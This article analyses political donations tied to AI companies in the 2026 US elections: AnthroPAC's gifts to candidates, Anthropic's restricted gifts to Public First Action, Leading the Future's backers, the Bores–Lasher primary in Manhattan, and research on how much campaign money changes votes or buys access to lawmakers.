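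AnthroPAC chooses which candidates receive its money, and its choices were very different from its donors' own. By 1 December it had given $198,250 to 81 candidates, according to Transformer, with $104,000 going to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. Almost all of them were already in Congress. It gave nothing to the seven candidates whom employees had supported directly.

James Risch, an Idaho Republican, received the most, with $7,500. Another 25 candidates received $3,500 each. A committee must be at least six months old to give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Until then the individual limit of $3,500 applies, so these gifts were probably the most the committee could give at the time. The 25 included Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the draft bill that would preempt laws like SB 53.

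AnthroPAC also gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees that run House and Senate campaigns, two Republican and two Democratic. It gave $63,500 to other political committees, including several tied to groups of members of Congress, such as the Congressional Black Caucus.

Large companies commonly use their committees this way to stay on good terms with sitting members of both parties. A gift to Obernolte makes sense for a company that wants to be heard while he drafts a federal AI law, but it would be an odd choice for someone who mainly wanted to protect the state laws that Bores and Wiener wrote. About 40 people funded both approaches. They may have seen no conflict, since a bill in Congress needs both sponsors and opponents who are willing to talk.

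AnthroPAC's gifts to 81 candidates totaled less than employees gave Wiener alone, and $1,500 or $2,500 is a small part of a sitting senator's campaign budget. The PAC's donors could have given the same money to candidates directly, but giving it through AnthroPAC attaches the company's name.

### The company's own $40 million

None of the money described so far came from company funds. Anthropic's own political money went to the nonprofit Public First Action in two gifts of $20 million, which together are more than seven times the total of the individual gifts on Transformer's list.

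Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift on 12 February without mentioning any limit on its use. In the announcement, the company complained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups that opposed AI safeguards, and many readers took the gift as money to counter those groups. Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer were among the outlets that assumed it would help pay for election spending.

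In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson then disclosed for the first time that the company had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. When Anthropic announced the second gift on 21 July, it said the restriction applied to both gifts and covered all elections for federal, state or local office.

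Anthropic may have imposed the restriction more to protect itself legally than to stay out of the midterms, because a contractor that paid for campaign advertising through a nonprofit would risk breaking the ban. Employees who donated their own money did not face that risk.

### Whether the restriction mattered

A restriction on a gift has little effect if the gift frees other money for the restricted purpose. Suppose Public First Action had set aside $20 million from other donors for public education. It could use Anthropic's $20 million for that work instead and spend the other donors' $20 million on election advertisements. The gift would then increase election spending even though none of Anthropic's money bought advertisements. The gift would free no money if the nonprofit would otherwise not have done the education work.

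Public First Action had other money that Anthropic's contribution could free up. By 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic. In the second quarter the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. If it kept to the restriction on Anthropic's money, all of that came from other donors, whose names it does not disclose.

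A gift restricted to education can also raise the amount a nonprofit may spend on elections. Under tax law, election work may not be the primary activity of a nonprofit of this type, and lawyers have usually taken this to mean that it must make up less than half of the nonprofit's spending. If Public First Action spent $60 million from other donors, it could put just under $30 million into elections. Spending another $20 million restricted to education would bring the total to $80 million and the election limit to just under $40 million. Anthropic's first and second gifts would therefore each have allowed up to $10 million more in election spending. Transformer noted that the nonprofit might have to keep its election spending well below half, in which case the increase would be smaller.

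The nonprofit does not seem to have needed that room by the summer. The $10 million it gave Jobs and Democracy PAC was about a sixth of what it had raised from donors other than Anthropic. It could have paid for all of its known support for Bores without Anthropic's money.

There is no sign that the restricted gift indirectly paid for election advertising, but an outsider cannot rule it out without seeing the nonprofit's budget. Transformer's suggestion in April that Public First might be "a paper tiger" without Anthropic's money looks weaker, since Jobs and Democracy PAC took in more than $13 million from the nonprofit and the Public First super PAC in the quarter that followed. About $3 million of that can be traced to Amodei and the five employees. Amodei gave his $1 million in May, a few weeks after the restriction became public and about a month before the primary. The timing is consistent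 with individuals making up for what the company could not do, but also with a donor responding to the approaching primary.

Anthropic's gift probably helped Public First's side even though the money could not be spent on campaigns. Transformer thought that the apparent backing of a fast-growing AI company had made Public First look like a serious rival to Leading the Future, and might have drawn in other donors. Politicians who wanted to regulate AI could also expect help if the industry attacked them. The group had that reputation for two months before outsiders learned of the restriction.

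Education is also hard to distinguish from electioneering. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and told viewers to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The advertisement may count as education under the tax rules because it did not ask anyone to vote for him, but it would have improved most viewers' opinion of him.

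### OpenAI's president and his staff

OpenAI's largest donor and its employees funded opposite sides. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. By the end of June the super PAC had raised $75.8 million, about 99% of it from these four people.

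Reports that credit the Brockmans with $50 million count different things. Fearn reported that the couple had promised $50 million to Leading the Future's wider effort and had paid half of it. Mission Local reported that they had already given a total of $50 million to Leading the Future's network and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers set up partly to counter the network Brockman was funding. Guardrails Alliance supports tighter safety rules for AI companies and campaigns for workers' rights. Mission Local counted $205,000 from two OpenAI employees because it relied on filings up to June. The higher figure includes gifts that Guardrails Alliance described to WIRED before they appeared in filings.

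As at Anthropic, most of the money came from very few people. Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of the total, in addition to his $200,000 for Dream NYC. He told WIRED that giving was an "easy" decision, and that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Fearn put Cerón Uribe's total, including gifts to candidates, at $428,000 or more. That includes $14,000 for Wiener, twice the legal maximum, so the records probably list one $7,000 gift twice.

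Guardrails Alliance had raised $741,778 of its $15 million target by the end of June. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future more than 100 times what the seven employees gave to oppose it. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees gave AI-focused super PACs about three times as much as their chief executive did.

OpenAI called Brockman's gifts personal, but Nathan Leamer, the head of Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, told Transformer in a text message in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. The nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Leamer later said that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that no group in its network had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

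Leamer may have been using OpenAI's name loosely to mean its president's money. That would show that someone working inside the network saw little difference between the two, not that OpenAI paid. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had also advised on setting up the network, although the company says he has no current role in it. Employees pressed Lehane about the relationship at a tense meeting in May, and several welcomed the company's statement of 1 June. One said they could now show congressional staff that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI.

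## What the money achieved

Transformer wrote in May that employees of AI companies were giving hard money "at levels that could help decide Congressional races". The clearest test was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Anthropic's employees had given more to Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, than to any other candidate for Congress in the tracker. He lost by 4,303 votes to Micah Lasher, also a state assemblyman.

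### The New York primary

| Candidate | Votes | Share | Raised by 3 June | Raised per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% | $2.62 million | $62 |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% | $3.65 million | $97 |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% | $3.92 million | $334 |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% | $0.57 million | $74 |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% | $6.65 million | $1,009 |

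The candidates did not finish in order of how much their campaigns raised. Conway, a lawyer and former Republican activist who ran on impeaching President Trump, raised the most but came fifth. Lasher beat three candidates whose campaigns had raised more than his.

Anthropic employees gave $263,000, about 7% of what Bores had raised by 3 June. An early-June version of Transformer's tracker also lists $73,800 from Google employees, $57,500 from OpenAI, $23,000 from Microsoft and $16,250 from Meta employees. Together, employees of the five companies gave about $434,000, or 12% of the money he had raised. The true share was probably a little higher, because the figures for the other four companies seem to stop at the end of March.

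Most of his other money also came from outside the district. City & State (2026) found that 16% of the first $2.2 million he raised came from Manhattan, compared with 41% for Schlossberg and 68% for Lasher.

Published totals for outside spending supporting Bores range from $5.5 million to $19 million, because reporters counted on different dates and included different groups. In early June, Transformer's tracker showed $3.01 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, $1.90 million from You Can Push Back (a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen), and about $580,000 from Dream NYC. By 17 June, according to Brown and colleagues, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million and Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million.

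*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the later figure of about $15 million, which covers only the Public First network. Adding Dream NYC's $2.48 million and the $1.9 million that Larsen's group had already spent brings the total to a little over $19 million, which agrees with Rogelberg's total for all the super PACs that favour AI safeguards.

One network, Leading the Future, did the spending against Bores. It had spent $4.17 million by early June and $7.6 million by the middle of the month, and its final total was more than $8.1 million. The mid-June figure appears in the headline of Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. The same headline described Anthropic as spending $10 million to rescue him, although the company had barred its own gifts from use in elections.

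These sums add up to the "$27 million proxy war" in Rogelberg's headline, which leaves out the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave to help Lasher. Bloomberg's money must have gone to an outside group, because he could give Lasher's campaign no more than $7,000. In total, about $19 million in outside money supported Bores, and about $18 million opposed him or supported Lasher, his main opponent. Because these amounts were nearly equal, Bores's defeat is poor evidence either that outside money has no effect or that Leading the Future's attacks worked.

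Lasher had other advantages, including endorsements from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Kathy Hochul. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) described him as having most of the Democratic establishment behind him, while Bores had strong union backing. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected, and also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, Bores's part of the district.

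AI policy gave voters little basis for choosing between Lasher and Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). When an interviewer asked, Bores could not name a policy on which they disagreed.

### The $105,000 that Bores could not spend

Thirty of the 47 Anthropic employees who gave Bores $1,000 or more gave him the full $7,000. Each could give only $3,500 for the primary, so the other $3,500 had to be for a general election that he never reached. That general-election money came to $105,000, or 40% of the $263,000, which left at most $158,000 to help him beat Lasher in the primary. Transformer's list shows each of the 30 gifts as two contributions, which is consistent with one payment for each election.

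The campaign had until 22 August, 60 days after the primary, to refund the $105,000 or get the donors' agreement to use it elsewhere. It was in a good position to pay, with $1.79 million in the bank on 3 June, though part of that was general-election money from other donors. The tracker lists gifts but not refunds. Any refunds would appear in the FEC reports the campaign filed after the primary.

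In the comments on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked whether ActBlue would return the second $3,500 automatically. Someone replied suggesting that donors set a reminder for September 2026 and contact the campaign if the money had not arrived by then. A donor who forgot might have given twice as much as intended without having any more effect on the primary.

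### Whether more hard money would have changed the result

The supporters who urged people to give to Bores had estimated that $300 would bring him about one extra vote. At that rate, the $158,000 brought him roughly 530 votes, about an eighth of the margin by which he lost. If he could have spent all $434,000 from the five companies' employees on the primary, it would have brought him about 1,450 votes, a third of the margin.

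Closing the gap at the same price would have taken another $1.3 million, or 369 more people giving $3,500 each. That is about eight times the number of Anthropic employees who gave him $1,000 or more. It would be a lot of donors for one House campaign, but possible for a company with thousands of well-paid staff.

The price of $300 a vote cannot have held for very large sums, though. At that price, $19 million in super PAC support would have brought Bores more than 63,000 votes, but he received 37,637. Even after subtracting the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him, the remainder would account for nearly all his votes. Super PAC money probably wins far fewer votes per dollar than a campaign's own money, as Transformer argued, and the effect of each extra dollar probably falls quickly once voters have seen a great many advertisements. That decline would also have made extra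 hard money less valuable by June, because most voters in the district had by then heard a good deal about Bores.

Bores's campaign was not short of cash either. Twenty days before the vote, it had spent only about half of what it had raised. Campaigns often save money for the final weeks, but his had long since raised enough hard money to pay for an office and staff.

The best remaining argument for the employees' gifts is that they helped him become a serious candidate, as supporters had hoped. He raised impressive sums early, but his poll numbers did not rise at the same time. A survey in the first week of February, when he had already raised about $2.2 million, put him at 9%. In late February, two polls taken within days of each other put him at 20% and 11%, and by May he was level with Lasher at 20% or a little more. If the early money helped, it did so by paying for later campaigning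 or by persuading unions and other politicians to support him.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, instead attributed the rise to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Encode AI campaigns for the kind of law Bores wrote, so Calvin has an interest in showing that attacks on legislators who write such laws fail. The timing fits his account, but Bores's allies were spending millions on him in the same months and his own campaign had spent $1.87 million by 3 June, so the effect of the backlash can't be separated from the effect of that spending in the polls.

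Supporters gave Bores only a 20% chance of winning when he entered the race, but thought backing him was worthwhile anyway. His defeat alone doesn't show whether that estimate was right.

### How the other candidates did

Manny Rutinel won the Democratic nomination in Colorado's 8th District and unseated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in November, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). If hard money from Anthropic's employees helped decide any race, it was most likely this one.

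The district is one of the closest in the country, and its 2022 and 2024 elections were both decided by less than one percentage point. Outside AI spending was also much lower than in Manhattan. You Can Push Back spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary, and the Public First network spent $600,000 opposing Evans. The $191,863 that Anthropic's employees gave Rutinel equaled about 12% of that combined total, while their gifts to Bores equaled about 1.4% of the outside money supporting him.

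Rutinel could also use the whole of each gift. At least $74,000 of the employees' money was above the primary limit, so he could spend it on the race against Evans. If Rutinel raised about $2.4 million, which is typical for a new House member, Anthropic's employees gave about 8% of it, close to their share of Bores's receipts.

Even so, 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. A Democrat running for a seat that a Republican had won by less than a point in 2024 might well have won without help from people in the AI industry.

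In Michigan's Senate race, the employees gave $63,000 to Mallory McMorrow and $28,600 to Abdul El-Sayed, who beat her for the Democratic nomination and then beat the Republican, Mike Rogers, in November. All of McMorrow's money came in maximum gifts, so half of it, $31,500, was for the general election and she could not use it. Together with the $105,000 for Bores, that makes $136,500, or about 17% of everything the employees gave to the seven campaigns in the tracker. El-Sayed's $28,600 was far too small a part of a statewide Senate campaign to have decided either election.

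Scott Wiener advanced from his primary in San Francisco and, in late June, faced what The Information called a competitive general election for Nancy Pelosi's seat. California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, so a Democrat in a safe district can still face a hard race in November. Donations for the general election are therefore much more useful there than in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary decides the seat. About $88,000 of the $202,199 that Anthropic employees gave Wiener was above the primary limit.

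The gifts to Valerie Foushee and Colin Allred were too small for either candidate's result to be useful evidence about employee donations.

### AI super PACs in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who took the total from White's tracker. Among competitive general elections, they spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

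White's headline numbers look worse, but they combine AI with cryptocurrency. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which the two industries' super PACs had spent money, and the side they backed had lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing money was the crypto industry's spending in one race, the Ohio Senate contest that Sherrod Brown won. The AI groups' own bets, taken from White's list, were much smaller:

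| Race | AI super PAC money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
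| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary; $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |

About $7.6 million of this went to the losing side and $2.5 million to the winning side. Party explains these results better than money does. Eight of the nine Republicans in these races lost, whether AI groups had supported or opposed them. Public First's network backed a losing Republican in Alabama and a winning Democrat in Colorado.

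The money spent against Buckhout in North Carolina came from Guardrails Alliance, which some OpenAI employees helped fund. Her primary support came from Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund. She lost in the same Democratic year as the others, so her defeat is weak evidence that the employees' side spent its money better.

Super PACs can report much higher success rates by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto network, counted 86 winners in 93 races. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's Democratic arm also supported some likely winners. According to Citation Needed's *New York*, it spent $289,695 supporting Yvette Clarke, a Brooklyn congresswoman. She won her primary with 68% of the vote.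 Stan reported that Leading the Future also spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

The two industries did better in primaries. White's *Election results* followed 88 seats from the primaries to November. In those seats, the industries spent $133.8 million before the general election, 72% of it on the winning side. That share is also inflated by spending on candidates who were likely to win anyway, but it fits the idea that money has more effect when voters cannot simply choose by party.

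None of this measures the effect of hard money. The super PACs chose different candidates than Anthropic's employees did, and they spent mostly on advertising, while a campaign also pays for staff and canvassing. The employees' candidates in the tracker were all Democrats, so they would have done well in November even if hard money had no effect. Soft money also supported the winner in Rutinel's race, which makes it hard to credit that victory to hard money alone or to conclude from the super PACs' losses that soft money is useless.

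### Research on spending and votes

Studies of many elections provide better evidence of what campaign money achieves than a single election can. Candidates who spend more usually win more often, but donors also prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the money. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, addressed this by comparing House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, since their appeal stayed roughly constant while their spending changed. He found that an extra $100,000, about $250,000 in today's money, raised a candidate's vote share by about a third of a percentage point.

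By that estimate, everything Anthropic's employees gave Rutinel was worth about a quarter of a percentage point if he spent it all on the general election. That could have decided the race in his district in a year as close as 2022 or 2024, but it would have decided few races elsewhere. The estimate is rough because the races Levitt studied took place between 1972 and 1990, and campaigns have changed a lot since then.

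Experiments point to a similar or smaller effect. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or a visit close to election day rarely changes that.

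The same researchers found that campaigns can persuade people in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and voters often know little about them. That supports the employees' decision to concentrate on primaries. It also means that the second $3,500 of a maximum gift usually goes to the general election, where it is least likely to change a vote.

Timing also matters. In January 2006, the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues choose at random when its television advertisements would start in different parts of the state. They reported in *How Large and Long-lived Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the advertisements strongly raised Perry's support, but that the effect had mostly gone within a week or so. A candidate who receives $173,000 in October therefore gains little by spending it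 on television straight away. It makes more sense to use the money to hire staff or impress other donors, or to save it for June.

None of these studies directly tests Transformer's claim that a dollar of hard money is worth more than a dollar of super PAC money. A fair test would compare similar candidates who differed mainly in which kind of money they had. The discount on airtime and the control over staff and message make the claim plausible, but the size of the difference is unknown.

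### Access to lawmakers

A donation may also help the donor after the election, even if it changed no votes. The best evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between members of Congress and groups of their constituents, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some of the offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

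Of the offices that knew the visitors were donors, 12.5% made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, about five times the 2.4% among offices that believed they would be meeting constituents.

Thirty-five Anthropic employees gave $1,000 or more to Rutinel, who will take his seat in January 2027. The experiment suggests that his office would be more willing to meet with them than with strangers. Most of them are not his constituents, which would normally count against them. But they know a great deal about a subject on which he has already written a bill, so he might have wanted to hear from them even if they had not donated.

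Gaining access to politicians is much easier than changing the law. *Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) examined whether a company's share price rose when a candidate supported by its political action committee (PAC) won a very close election. On average, it found no significant gain. Investors apparently did not expect the winner to do the company valuable favours. The study covered companies' PACs, not gifts from individual employees, so it is more relevant to AnthroPAC than to the donors who supported Bores.

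In New York, Lasher pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as the man he had beaten, Rogelberg reported, so the losing side may still get much of the policy it wanted. The donors did lose the chance to have a congressman with a computer engineer's background who had made AI his main subject and would have owed them some gratitude. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

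Legislators received a mixed signal. Bores lost, but the winner also supported the RAISE Act. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had attacked AI super PACs during the campaign, won his race for the state senate. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

### The cost of taking technology money

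In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies". During the campaign, Bores's opponents had accused him of being beholden to billionaires and said he would be a puppet of the crypto industry, because Larsen was paying for advertisements on his behalf. Leading the Future complained similarly about "dark-money super PACs" in a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, though its own donors were also technology billionaires.

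These attacks were mostly about super PACs, which supports Brendan Steinhauser's view that hard money attracts less hostility. The Information reported that Sam Liccardo, a California congressman, similarly thought voters would not mind contributions that were not "billionaire-size", so he had been trying to direct modest sums from technology donors to other Democrats.

Still, direct donations had a drawback for Bores that super PAC spending did not, because they appeared in his own fundraising reports. City & State used the candidates' reports to compare local and outside donors, and found that five-sixths of his money came from outside Manhattan. That share was awkward for a sitting assemblyman running where he already held office, and donations from San Francisco increased it.

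It is uncertain how much any of this hurt him. Rogelberg's article cites a March NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But it also cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by the firm Blue Rose Research, in which AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues. An accusation about AI money may matter less to most voters than the amount of coverage suggests.

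Some people in the industry have nevertheless begun to doubt that the money is useful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, has predicted that candidates may reject it.

A candidate could refuse only part of the AI money. Bores could have returned the $263,000 from Anthropic's employees, about 7% of what he had raised, but he could not have stopped Jobs and Democracy PAC or Larsen from spending millions on him. A pledge to take no AI money would therefore mainly block gifts of $3,500 from individuals and leave in place the super PAC advertising that his opponents had attacked.
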